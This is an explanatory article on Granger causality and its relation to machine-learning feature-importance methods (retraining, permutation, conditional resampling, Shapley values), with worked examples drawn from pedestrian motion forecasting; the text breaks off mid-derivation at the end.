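# Granger causality and feature importance: when a forecaster's loss of accuracy indicates causal influence

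## Time series, forecasts and causal graphs

Granger causality, introduced by the economist Clive Granger in a 1969 paper, is a statistical notion of causation between quantities recorded over time. Put briefly, a series X Granger-causes a series Y if the past of X improves the best forecast of Y made from the rest of the available past. Feature importance, a closely related idea in machine learning, is a loose family of methods for scoring how much an input (a "feature") contributes to a model's predictions. A common method compares a forecaster's accuracy with and without the feature. The comparison is nearly the same in both fields, but researchers using Granger causality also treat the loss of accuracy as evidence that the missing series influences the target. That inference is sound only under some conditions, and stating them requires some terms from forecasting and causal graph theory.

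### One question, put in two ways

To study whether other pedestrians influence where a person walks, one can record everyone's positions, train a program to predict the next few seconds of one person's path, and see whether the predictions get worse without the neighbours. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) did this with several programs, measuring the average distance error of the best among several predicted paths. On ETH-UCY, a standard collection of five scenes with 1,536 pedestrians, a program called Trajectron++ had an error of 0.30 with the neighbours in its input and 0.31 without them. On recordings of professional basketball, removing the other players raised the error from 4.86 to 6.62. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019), some forecasters received the true future positions of a pedestrian's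 12 closest neighbours, and none could use this information.

The other approach is to intervene. In *Is the neighborhood of interaction in human crowds metric, topological, or visual?*, Wirth, Dachner and colleagues (2023) had ten participants in virtual-reality headsets each walk among 12 virtual people. Partway through a trial, the experimenters turned 0, 3, 6, 9 or all 12 of the virtual people 10 degrees to the left or right and recorded which way the participant went. Participants turned too, further in a dense crowd than in a sparse one, and the difference between the two crowds grew with the number of neighbours who had turned.

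These results are compatible. Wirth and colleagues had asked their participants to walk with the crowd, whereas a person on an ordinary street may seldom have reason to react to anyone. The forecasters may also have missed reactions that were there, a limitation that Makansi and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. Still, the two studies answer different questions, one about *predictive causality* and the other about *structural causality*, to use the terms in *One Thing Leads to Another*, a recent tutorial by Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026). Predictive causality means that X is useful for predicting Y. Structural causality means that setting X to different values changes the probabilities of Y's values.

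### Series, forecasts and losses

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at successive times, usually evenly spaced. $X_t$ is the value at time $t$. A lag is the number of steps between two values, so $X_{t-2}$ is $X$ at lag 2 relative to time $t$. A forecaster is any rule that predicts a later value from past ones, such as a formula with two coefficients or a large neural network.

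A loss scores a forecast against what happened, and lower is better. Squared-error loss is the square of the difference, so if the forecast heading is 3 degrees and the actual heading is 5, the loss is 4. Log loss, which machine learning also calls cross-entropy loss, applies to probability forecasts and is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that someone will cross the road, the loss with natural logarithms is 0.22 if the person crosses and 1.61 if not. If 80% is the true chance, this forecaster's expected loss is 0.50. A forecaster that always answers 50% would average 0.69, and an overconfident one that always answers 99% would average 0.93. For a continuous quantity such as a position, the forecaster supplies a probability density, which can exceed 1, so log loss can be negative. Trajectron++ scored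 −0.33 on the pedestrian scenes both with and without neighbours.

Engineers fit a forecaster's parameters on *training data*, but the loss on that data is a poor guide to quality. *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) gives the example of a function that has zero training error because it matches every training example, but is worthless because it is wrong everywhere else. The loss that matters is the expected loss on new cases, which engineers estimate on *test data* not used for fitting, such as a later stretch of the series or a set of unseen scenes.

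In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) scored each road user around a car by how much its presence helped or hurt a trained forecaster, then added the road users to the input one at a time, most helpful first. A few improved the forecast and many made it worse. The harm was much greater on scenes outside the training set, where it nearly cancelled the benefit, which suggests that the forecaster had overfitted to its training scenes. An *optimal forecaster* uses all the statistical information in its inputs about the target for the loss in question. Adding an input cannot increase its expected loss, because it can ignore a useless input. Its *forecast gain* from a feature, the fall in expected loss when the feature's past joins the other inputs, is therefore zero or positive.

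### Conditional independence

Two variables $X$ and $Y$ are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable $Z$, written $X \perp Y \mid Z$, if this holds once $Z$ is known, whatever its value. Equivalently, $p(x,y \mid z) = p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)$.

Two strangers, one quick to react and one slow, wait at a pedestrian crossing where the light is green half the time. Each walks with probability 0.9 on green and 0.1 on red, and neither reacts to the other. Each walks half the time, so if their decisions were independent, both would walk 25% of the time. Instead, both walk 41% of the time (half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01), and when the quick one walks, the slow one also walks 82% of the time. The decisions are dependent, but they are independent given the light, because on green the slow one walks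 90% of the time, and on red 10%, whatever the quick one has done.

The same numbers expressed as expected log loss, for the best possible forecast of the slow walker:

| What the forecaster knows | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.69 |
| the quick walker's decision | 0.47 |
| the light | 0.33 |
| the light and the quick walker's decision | 0.33 |

Under log loss, adding X to Z improves the best forecast of Y if and only if Y depends on X given Z. Squared error can miss this dependence, because the best forecast under it is the average of Y given the inputs, and X may change the spread of Y without changing its average.

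### Structural causal models and their graphs

The crossing example also shows why a gain in forecast accuracy needs interpreting. The quick walker's step comes before the slow walker's and predicts it, but holding the quick walker back would not affect the slow one. Stating this precisely requires a model of what happens when someone intervenes.

A structural causal model has one assignment per variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and its own noise term. The noise terms are independent of each other. Peters and colleagues prefer the word "assignment" to "equation" because an assignment has a direction, with the left side taking its value from the right side. In a model for time series, each direct cause is a value at an earlier step or, if the model allows instantaneous effects, at the same step.

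Imagine three people walking in file, with B behind A and C behind B. Let $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ be the angles, in degrees, by which each departs from straight ahead at second $t$:

$$A_t := 0.5\,A_{t-1} + N^A_t$$
$$B_t := 0.5\,B_{t-1} + 0.5\,A_{t-1} + N^B_t$$
$$C_t := 0.5\,C_{t-1} + 0.5\,B_{t-1} + N^C_t$$

The noise terms are normally distributed with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Each follower keeps half of their own deviation and, after a one-second delay, picks up half of the deviation of the person in front.

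The *full time graph* of this system has one node for every person at every second, and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Arrows run from $A_{t-1}$ to $A_t$ and $B_t$, from $B_{t-1}$ to $B_t$ and $C_t$, and from $C_{t-1}$ to $C_t$. This pattern repeats infinitely in both directions. The *summary graph* has one node per series, with an arrow from one series to another if the full time graph has such an arrow at any lag. Here it is A → B → C. (In the convention of Peters and colleagues, it omits the influence of a series on itself.) The summary graph discards the lags and can contain loops that the full time graph does not. If A also glanced back and drifted along with B a second late, the summary graph would have arrows both ways between A and B, but the full time graph would still have no loops.

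*Case Studies of Causal Discovery from IT Monitoring Time Series* (2023) points out that a recording usually contains one value for each node, which is too little to infer an arbitrary full time graph. The usual remedy is to assume *causal stationarity*, meaning that the same arrows and mechanisms recur at every step, so a finite window represents the whole graph. This does not require the values to be statistically stable. Butler and colleagues give the example of a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus new noise, so the variance grows without limit even though the mechanism never changes.

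An *intervention* replaces the assignment of one variable and leaves the other assignments unchanged. Suppose someone holds B at 10 degrees from second 1 onwards, usually written $do(B_t := 10)$. The expected heading of C is then 5 degrees at second 2, 7.5 at second 3 and 8.75 at second 4, and it continues to approach 10. The expected heading of A stays at 0. Observing B at 10 degrees without intervening suggests that A was off course too, and the best estimate of A's heading one second earlier is 4.3 degrees. If someone forced B to that heading, it provides no such evidence about A.

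A variable that has no effect on Y can predict it much better than a cause of Y does. In one textbook model from Peters and colleagues, $X_1$ causes Y and Y causes $X_2$, which copies Y with little noise. Predicting Y from $X_2$ alone gives a mean squared error of about 0.1, compared with 1 for predicting it from $X_1$ alone, but intervening on $X_2$ has no effect on Y. Forecasting from the past avoids this problem, since an effect cannot precede its cause, but it does not avoid the problem in the crossing example.

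### Reading independence off a graph

A causal graph implies independences between variables, which one can find by inspecting its paths. A path is any route along the arrows, in either direction, and the independences depend on how the arrows meet at each variable on the way.

In a *chain*, such as $A_{t-2} \to B_{t-1} \to C_t$, the first and last variables are dependent through the middle one and become independent once it is known. A *fork* has a common cause in the middle, like the light at the crossing. In the file of walkers, $A_{t-1}$ is the middle of one fork, with arrows to both $A_t$ and $B_t$. The headings of A and B in the same second therefore have a correlation of 0.27, even though neither acts on the other within that second, and the correlation disappears once $A_{t-1}$ is known.

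A *collider*, where two arrows meet head to head, behaves the opposite way. Its two causes may be independent, but they become dependent once its value is known. Peters and colleagues borrow an example from Jordan Ellenberg in which half of all men are handsome and half are friendly, independently of each other. A man who is both is in a relationship with probability 0.9, and any other man with probability 0.1. Among single men, 10% of the handsome ones are friendly, compared with 50% of the rest. Neither trait affects the other, so the association comes entirely from selecting single men.

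Judea Pearl's general criterion is called *d-separation*. A set of known variables S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider such that neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. In the file of walkers, $B_{t-1}$ and $C_{t-1}$ together d-separate $A_{t-2}$ from $C_t$. $B_{t-1}$ alone does not, because earlier headings of A also affect $C_t$ through $C_{t-1}$. A forecaster of C that already has the past of B and C therefore gains nothing from the past of A, even though A influences C through B.

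### Assumptions that tie the graph to the data

d-separation is a property of a graph, while independence is a property of data. To argue from one to the other, researchers make assumptions, four of which come up constantly.

Under the *causal Markov condition*, each variable is independent of its non-effects once its direct causes are known. This condition holds automatically in a structural causal model with independent noise terms, as *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (2020) notes.

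*Faithfulness* is the converse: the data show no independences beyond those that the graph implies.

*Causal minimality* holds when deleting any arrow from the graph would break the Markov condition. Given the Markov condition, faithfulness implies minimality, so minimality is the weaker assumption.

*Causal sufficiency* means that no unobserved variable is a common cause of two observed ones. *Large Causal Models for Temporal Causal Discovery* (Kougioulis, Gkorgkolis and colleagues, 2026) includes an exception in its definition for a common cause that has the same value in every case. For example, an unrecorded traffic light would not violate causal sufficiency if it were always green.

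## How Granger defined causality by forecast improvement

The mathematician Norbert Wiener suggested in 1956 that prediction could define causation. *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy* (Maziarz, 2015) quotes him as calling one signal causal to another if the first signal's past makes the second easier to predict.

Granger came to his definition of causality through economics. He had been working with the cross-spectrum, which splits two series into oscillations of different frequencies and measures, at each frequency, how closely the series move together and which one leads. According to the memoir *Clive Granger* by Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), this work made him think about connections between two variables, and a paper by Wiener then led him to his concept of causality. The cross-spectrum was of little help when influence ran both ways. If firms advertise more when sales are good,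 and sales also respond to advertising, each series leads the other and the measured lead is hard or impossible to interpret. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, therefore set out to define causality and feedback in a way that data could test.

### The definition

Let $U$ be all the information in the universe up to the previous time step, and let $U - X$ be the same information without the series $X$. Write $\sigma^2(Y \mid U)$ for the error variance of the best least-squares forecast of $Y_t$ from $U$. Then $X$ causes $Y$ if

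$$\sigma^2(Y \mid U) < \sigma^2(Y \mid U - X).$$

If $Y$ also causes $X$, there is feedback.

Correlation is symmetrical, so the definition gets a direction by assuming that the future cannot cause the past. Granger's *Testing for Causality* (2001), a reprint of a 1980 essay, shows why some such assumption is needed. Suppose that X and Y are the only variables in the universe, that they are strongly correlated, and that God reveals that X does not cause Y. The correlation might then persuade someone that Y causes X. In a time series, the order of events provides the extra knowledge needed to infer a direction.

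The definition also requires that X contain information about Y that exists nowhere else. The quick walker at the pedestrian crossing fails this requirement because $U$ includes the colour of the light, so Granger's definition correctly excludes the walker as a cause.

Granger noticed that his definition gives odd results for series with no randomness. If Y rises by exactly the same amount at every step, its own past predicts it perfectly, so no other series can improve the forecast and none counts as a cause. He conceded that this may go against common sense, but found it difficult to devise a testable definition that covers such cases.

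### From the universe to a list of series

Granger called the use of all the information in the universe the "one completely unreal aspect" of his definitions, since nobody can forecast from it. He therefore supposed that all the relevant information consists of numerical series belonging to some set $D$, and compared forecasts from all of $D$ with forecasts from $D$ without $X$. Any conclusion about causality is then relative to $D$. If $D$ omits a series that drives both $X$ and $Y$, the comparison may produce what he called spurious causality (discussed in a later section on hidden common causes).

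This substitution changes the meaning of the result. Hendry (2017), in *Granger Causality*, distinguishes Granger non-causality, a property of the process that generates the data, from *empirical* Granger non-causality, a property of a model that contains some chosen variables. Neither property establishes the other. X may pass the test because it is a good proxy for an omitted cause of Y, or a genuine link may fail it because other omitted causes, or errors in measuring X, mask it. Hendry concludes that adding lags of a variable to a model and checking their significance "certainly confuses correlations with causes", unless someone can prove that the model contains every relevant variable. Hendry and Teräsvirta point out that adding further series to the analysis can reverse the result in either direction.

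Granger made two more simplifications. He allowed only linear forecasts, which are weighted sums of past values, because the best possible forecast may depend on the past in complicated ways. He also kept error variance as the criterion, while admitting that another criterion might give a different answer. His paper goes on to test "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D".

### The linear test, step by step

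Take two recorded series and ask whether X Granger-causes Y. Start with a regression of Y on its own last $p$ values:

$$Y_t = a_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i Y_{t-i} + e_t .$$

Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize $S_1$, the sum of the squared errors $e_t$. The model must include Y's own lags because Y may influence X. If it does, X's past contains information about Y's past, and could predict Y even if X has no effect on Y.

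Next, add the last $q$ values of X and fit all the coefficients again:

$$Y_t = a'_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{p} a'_i Y_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{q} b_j X_{t-j} + u_t .$$

The new sum of squared errors is $S_2$. If every $b_j$ is zero, the past of X does not improve a linear forecast of Y. If any $b_j$ is not zero, the variance of $u_t$, the error with X's past included, is smaller than the variance of $e_t$, the error without it, and X Granger-causes Y relative to this pair of series. The usual measure of the improvement is the log ratio $\ln\left(\operatorname{var}(e_t)/\operatorname{var}(u_t)\right)$, which is zero when X's past does not improve the forecast. Retraining importance, a similar measure in machine learning, is the rise in test loss when engineers retrain a model without one feature.

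In a finite recording $S_2$ is never larger than $S_1$, because the longer regression could always set the new coefficients to zero. Chance alone makes it at least slightly smaller. The F-test asks whether the drop is larger than chance would plausibly produce. With $n$ usable time steps, the statistic is

$$F = \frac{(S_1 - S_2)/q}{S_2/(n - p - q - 1)},$$

which is the reduction in squared error per added coefficient, divided by the error variance that remains. If all the $b_j$ are zero and the recording is long enough, F approximately follows a known distribution. A value above the 95th percentile of that distribution leads the analyst to reject the hypothesis that X does not Granger-cause Y.

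Here is an example in which the truth is known:

$$Y_t = 0.5\,Y_{t-1} + 0.4\,X_{t-1} + N_t .$$

X is white noise, meaning that its values are independent of one another, and both X and $N$ have variance 1. A forecaster who knows the past of both series has error $N_t$, with variance 1. A forecaster who knows only the past of Y also misses the term $0.4\,X_{t-1}$, which that past doesn't help predict because $X_{t-1}$ has not yet affected any recorded value of Y. The second forecaster's error variance is therefore $1 + 0.4^2 = 1.16$, and the log ratio of the two variances is $\ln 1.16 = 0.148$.

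Whether the F-test detects this influence depends on the length of the recording. Suppose the estimated variances equal the true ones and $p = q = 1$. With 200 time steps, $S_1 = 232$, $S_2 = 200$ and $F = 31.5$, far above the 5% threshold of 3.9. With 20 time steps, $F = 2.7$ against a threshold of 4.5, so the test misses the influence even though it exists. A finding of "no significant Granger causality" can therefore simply mean that the recording was too short.

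The analyst must also choose $p$ and $q$. Maziarz regards this choice as partly arbitrary and cites a comparison of studies on money and income in which different choices led to conflicting findings.

Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, applied the definition to advertising and consumption. Advertising spending rises and falls with the economy, but firms often set their advertising budgets from sales or profits, so the correlation alone does not establish which way the influence runs. They judged each model by how well it forecast a later period that was not used to fit it, rather than by an F-test like the one above. They could not reject the hypothesis that total advertising has no causal effect on total consumption, and they found some evidence that consumption influences advertising. They added that their methods were poorly suited to detecting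 very slow effects, such as gradual cultural change caused by advertising.

### Conditional independence and transfer entropy

A linear test can miss an influence. If $Y_t = X_{t-1}^2 + N_t$, where $X$ and $N$ are independent normal noise with variance 1, then $X$ accounts for two thirds of the variance of $Y$. But a linear regression on $X_{t-1}$ doesn't improve the forecast of $Y_t$, because $Y_t$ tends to be large when $X_{t-1}$ is far from zero in either direction.

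Granger's 1980 essay gives a more general definition that uses probabilities instead of error variance. X causes Y if removing X from the information in the universe changes the probability that the next value of Y falls in some range. Maziarz lists three axioms behind this definition. The first is that the future cannot cause the past. The second is that the information contains no redundancy. Without this axiom, X could not count as a cause if an exact copy of it existed, because removing X would lose no information. The third, which is the most doubtful in economics, is that causal relationships keep the same direction over time. In Hendry's example, movements of money determined interest rates in the participating countries under the gold standard, but interest rates can affect flows of currency under floating exchange rates.

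For a finite set of series, the general definition becomes a statement of conditional independence. Write $X_{<t}$ for the whole past of X before time $t$, and $Z_{<t}$ for the past of all the other observed series. X does *not* Granger-cause Y if

$$Y_t \perp X_{<t} \mid (Y_{<t},\, Z_{<t}).$$

Conditional independence here means that someone who already knows the past of Y and Z would learn nothing about the present of Y from the past of X. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, adopted this definition because definitions based on linear forecasts are inadequate for discrete data, such as yes-or-no decisions. He also connected it to a rival test by the economist Christopher Sims, who asked whether the future of Y is related to the present of X once the past and present of Y are known. If X does not Granger-cause Y, there is no such relation. The converse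 can fail, but Chamberlain showed that it holds, under a weak technical condition, if the past of X is also known.

Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, measures how far the data depart from this independence:

$$T_{X \to Y} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p(Y_t \mid X_{<t},\, Y_{<t},\, Z_{<t})}{p(Y_t \mid Y_{<t},\, Z_{<t})}\right].$$

The two probabilities are those that the best possible forecasters would give to the actual outcome with and without the past of X. Transfer entropy is therefore an optimal forecaster's gain from the past of X, measured as the reduction in log loss, and it is zero exactly when X does not Granger-cause Y in the general sense. In the crossing example, the gain from watching the quick walker was 0.22 for a forecaster who could not see the light and zero for one who could.

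If all the series are jointly normal, transfer entropy and the linear test measure the same thing. The expected log loss of the best forecast of a normal variable with error variance $\sigma^2$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e \sigma^2)$. Subtracting the value for the forecaster who has X from the value for the one who lacks it leaves

$$T_{X \to Y} = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{without } X}}{\sigma^2_{\text{with } X}},$$

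which is half the log ratio. In the example with error variances of 1.16 and 1.00, assuming normal noise, the expected log loss falls from 1.493 to 1.419, and the transfer entropy is $0.148/2 = 0.074$ nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and 0.074 nats is 0.107 bits.) For data that are not normal the two can part company: when Y depends on the square of X, the linear log ratio is zero and the transfer entropy is positive.

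### Pairwise tests and full tests

With more than two series, the analyst must decide which of them to include in the baseline forecast. In a *pairwise test*, the analyst checks whether the past of X improves a forecast of Y that uses only Y's own past. In a *full test*, the baseline forecast uses the past of every observed series except X. Other writers call these tests "bivariate" and "conditional."

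The file of walkers, in which A influences B and B influences C, shows how much the answers can differ. The table gives the error variance of the best forecast of C's heading, in squared degrees.

| Forecast of C | Without the past of A | With the past of A |
|---|---|---|
| one second ahead, from the past of C (pairwise) | 36.0 | 32.7 |
| one second ahead, from the past of B and C (full) | 25.0 | 25.0 |
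| two seconds ahead, from the past of B and C | 39.4 | 37.5 |

A Granger-causes C in the pairwise test but not in the full test. Both results are correct, because A influences C only through B. A pairwise test detects indirect as well as direct influence, and it would also give a positive result if a third series drove both A and C. A full test removes these sources of forecast gain if the recording includes the series responsible.

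The bottom row of the table shows that A becomes useful again for forecasting C two seconds ahead, because A's present heading is about to affect B in a way that cannot be predicted from B's past. Renault and Dufour (1998) showed more generally that when the information includes series other than X and Y, X can fail to help forecast Y one step ahead but still help at longer horizons. They also derived the conditions under which X is useless up to any given horizon. A can therefore fail to Granger-cause C and still be a cause of C in the ordinary sense, and even be useful for forecasting C further ahead.

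Full tests are preferable, but they need more data than short recordings provide. With 100 series and five lags, each regression in a full test has 500 lag coefficients to estimate, compared with 10 in a pairwise test. Hendry complains that studies often claim evidence of Granger causality from models with only two variables, the case furthest from Granger's original definition, which used "all the information in the universe".

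### The dispute over the name

Many economists accept the test but object to calling the result causality. Edward Leamer preferred "precedence", and Francis Diebold's forecasting textbook uses "predictive causality". G. William Schwert, whom Maziarz quotes, wanted a clear distinction between causality and "incremental predictability". In a 1977 book, Granger himself and Paul Newbold wrote that a better term might be "temporally related". *Depends on what the word “cause” means*, a polemic on the economics website Mises Wire, quotes this remark while accusing the pair of abusing the English language.

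Because people act on what they expect, an effect can seem to precede its cause. Maziarz imagines companies that foresee inflation and stock up before prices rise. Their purchases come first and predict the inflation, although the expected inflation prompted the purchases. Hendry answers that expectations rest on past information, so whatever causes the purchases still lies in the past. This answer works for Granger's original definition, in which the universe of information includes everything the companies knew, but not for a test that uses only the purchase and price series and so omits the companies' reasons for buying.

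Maziarz reports that Granger defended his use of the word "causality" by saying that people may define terms as they like if they say what they mean. A lecturer who called one mathematical function by the usual name of another would annoy the students but would not be making a logical mistake. Maziarz accepts this and argues that the important question is whether the tests are informative. He concludes that no test outcome is useful to a researcher with no prior knowledge of the subject, because each outcome has several explanations. That seems too strong for the full test, which at least rules out explanations that run through the recorded series, but it is a fair warning about pairwise tests on unfamiliar data.

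Granger published further papers in 1980 and 1988 that, according to Hendry, sought to clarify the concept. In his Nobel lecture of 2003 he remarked that "many ridiculous papers appeared". Hendry and Teräsvirta, who describe his causality as "predictability", report that he was disappointed to see researchers test it mainly on the data they had used to fit their models, when he had meant it as a genuine forecasting exercise. In *Causality*, Granger (2004) compared his definitions with later ones by Kevin Hoover, Judea Pearl and Halbert White, and wrote in the abstract that there would be no conclusion.

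The first argument for Granger's definition is that it can be applied. Granger saw little practical use in discussing causality without time. Once his definition is restricted to a list of series, it requires only recordings of them and a forecasting method. Ashley and colleagues granted that the simplifications make wrong conclusions more likely, but thought a usable definition was worth that risk.

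Hendry's defence does not depend on whether the test finds causes. He lists ten areas of economic modelling in which Granger non-causality matters in its own right. One is forecasting under an assumed scenario, such as forecasting consumer spending given a fixed path of interest rates for the next two years. Treating that path as given makes sense only if spending does not feed back into interest rates, and part of checking this is to test whether past spending helps to predict them. Another area is cointegration, the theory for which Granger shared the 2003 Nobel Prize in economics. Two cointegrated series each wander without limit but never drift far apart, as spending and income tend to do. Granger showed that at least one of them must Granger-cause the other. When a gap opens between them, at least one must move to close it, so the size of the gap helps to predict that series' next movement.

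## What is measured when a feature is removed from a forecaster

Granger's test adds a series to a forecast and measures how much the error falls. Machine-learning engineers usually start with a forecaster that has all its inputs and take one away. They have several ways of doing this, which can give different results. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features such as temperature, season and day of the week. Shuffling each feature's values ranked the features differently from retraining the forest without each feature in turn. The two procedures measure different quantities, and only retraining amounts to a Granger comparison.

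### Use, information and influence

Someone who asks whether a feature matters may have any of three questions in mind:

- *Use*: does the output of this particular forecaster change when the feature's value changes?
- *Information*: does the feature carry information about the target that the other inputs lack?
- *Influence*: would setting the feature to a different value in the world change the target?

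At the pedestrian crossing, a good forecaster of the slow walker that lacks the light as an input will use the quick walker's decision, which carries information the other inputs lack. Once the light is added as an input, the decision adds no further information. The quick walker's decision doesn't influence the slow walker in either case. A forecaster may also use a feature that adds no information because it merely duplicates another, or ignore a useful feature because its training went badly.

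*Null importance* (2026) similarly distinguishes statistical, predictive, functional and causal relevance. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, separate a feature's importance to one trained model, to a training method, and to the best possible forecast. They warn that importance does not imply a causal effect.

A feature's importance to a forecaster can differ greatly from its causal effect. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026) compares the feature scores of a crisis forecaster with separate estimates of the features' causal effects. The local level of food prices ranked highest but had no detectable effect on the probability of a crisis three months later. Sudden rises in armed conflict ranked lowest, but their estimated effect was 1.7 or 4.9 percentage points, depending on the conflict database. The causal estimates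 come from statistical adjustment, not experiments, so they also rest on assumptions.

### The removal methods

Write $f$ for a trained forecaster, $X_j$ for the feature under study, $X_{-j}$ for all the other inputs and $L$ for the loss. *Retraining importance*, or leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), compares $f$ with a second forecaster $f_{-j}$, which the same training procedure produces from data that lack the feature:

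$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f(X))\right].$$

The alternative is *ablation*, which keeps the trained forecaster and changes its input. *Permutation importance* replaces the feature with a value $\tilde X_j$ drawn at random from its overall, or marginal, distribution. In practice, engineers shuffle the feature's column in the test data:

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f(X))\right], \qquad \tilde X_j \sim p(X_j).$$

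Shuffling a feature breaks its link to the target, but also its links to the other inputs. If the inputs include height and weight, the forecaster may receive a person two metres tall who weighs 30 kilograms. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) plots such cases and shows that some lie far from all the real data, where the forecaster must extrapolate.

*Conditional resampling* uses the same formula but draws $\tilde X_j$ from $p(X_j \mid X_{-j})$, so the replacement is plausible given the other inputs. Engineers seldom know this distribution. A common approximation predicts the feature from the other inputs and shuffles only the residual, the part the prediction missed. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) notes that this works if the residual is independent of the other inputs, as it is in jointly normal data.

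With a *fixed baseline*, the replacement is a constant $b$, such as zero or the feature's average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f(b, X_{-j}))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f(X))\right].$$

Zheng and Raskutti (2025), in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*, call replacing a feature with its average the dropout method. The constant can also be a mask, a special value that stands for "missing". If the forecaster was trained on examples with randomly masked inputs, its forecast with the feature masked can approximate that of a model retrained without the feature. If it was trained without masks, the mask is just another unfamiliar input.

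*Shapley values*, from cooperative game theory, average over subsets of the features. Let $v(S)$ be the amount by which the features in $S$ lower the expected loss, compared with a constant forecast. Suppose that someone adds the $p$ features one by one, in an order $\pi$, and let $\Delta_j(\pi)$ be the rise in $v$ when feature $j$ joins the features that came before it. The value of feature $j$ is its average rise over all $p!$ possible orders:

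$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\pi} \Delta_j(\pi).$$

The values add up to the total gain from all the features. To find $v(S)$, one can retrain a forecaster on each subset $S$, or keep one trained forecaster and average its output over the missing features, using either their marginal or their conditional distribution.

Permutation importance and fixed baselines are evidence about how the forecaster uses a feature, as are scores read from a network's weights or gradients, which a later section covers. Retraining and conditional resampling are evidence about the information the feature adds. What a Shapley value measures depends on how one computes $v(S)$. No method on this list measures influence directly, because changing the forecaster's inputs changes the forecast but not the recorded value of $Y$.

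### An input with an exact copy

Suppose $Y = X + N$, where $X$ and $N$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A forecaster of $Y$ receives both $X$ and an exact copy, $X'$. The forecast $0.5X + 0.5X'$ is optimal. Its error is $N$, so its expected squared error is 1. Forecasts that use only $X$ or only $X'$ are equally good, and training may produce any of the three.

| What happens to $X$ | Loss of $0.5X + 0.5X'$ | Loss of $X$ alone | Loss of $X'$ alone |
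|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| permuted | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| set to zero | 1.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| resampled given $X'$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| removed, model retrained | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| removed with $X'$, model retrained | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Permuting $X$ in the averaging forecaster leaves an error of $0.5X - 0.5\tilde X + N$, whose variance is $0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5$. Setting $X$ to zero leaves $0.5X + N$, with variance 1.25. Permuting increases the error variance more than zeroing does because it supplies wrong information as well as erasing the feature's information.

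Permutation importance is therefore 0.5, 2 or 0 for the same feature, depending on which of three equally accurate forecasters the engineer has. This is reasonable for a measure of use, since the three forecasters use $X$ to different extents. Retraining importance is 0 for all of them, because the retrained forecaster can use $X'$ instead. It is also 0 for $X'$, so an engineer who deleted every feature with zero retraining importance would delete both, which would remove all the information about $Y$ and double the loss.

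Refitted Shapley values, which use a model retrained on each subset of features, split the credit between $X$ and $X'$. Adding $X$ first lowers the loss from 2 to 1, while adding it after $X'$ doesn't lower the loss any further. The Shapley value of $X$ is the average of these two reductions, 0.5, and $X'$ also gets 0.5.

Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, state the general condition that the set of important features is unique only if no feature is an exact function of the others. Here, $\{X\}$ and $\{X'\}$ each qualify as a set of important features.

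Permutation can also give a high score to a feature unrelated to the target. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, $Y$ and $X_1$ are independent with variance 1, $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$, and the model is $f = x_1 - x_2$. On real data the two terms cancel, so the model always predicts 0, which is the optimal forecast, and the loss is 1. Shuffling $X_1$ raises the loss to the variance of $Y - \tilde X_1 + X_2$, which is 3. The permutation importance is therefore 2, although $X_1$ carries no information about $Y$. Conditional resampling would give 0, because $X_2$ determines $X_1$ and resampling would leave it unchanged.

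Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model on simulated data with two nearly identical inputs that were irrelevant to the target. The fitted model contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. The model's squared error on test data was about 0.01, and breaking the link between the two inputs would add about 0.26 to that error through this term alone.

*Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (Blesch, Watson and Wright, 2022) explains the problem in terms of hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis behind permutation is $X_j \perp \{Y, X_{-j}\}$, so a rejection may mean the feature is related to the target, to other inputs, or to both. The null hypothesis behind conditional resampling is $X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$, which concerns only what the feature adds to the other inputs' information about the target.

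### Retraining importance as a Granger comparison

The hypothesis $X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$ becomes Granger non-causality when the target is $Y_t$, the feature is the whole past of one series, $X_{<t}$, and the other inputs are the past of everything else, $(Y_{<t}, Z_{<t})$. Retraining without the feature then produces the baseline forecast of a full Granger test.

Under log loss the correspondence is exact for optimal forecasters. Retraining importance is then the forecast gain from the past of X, which is the transfer entropy:

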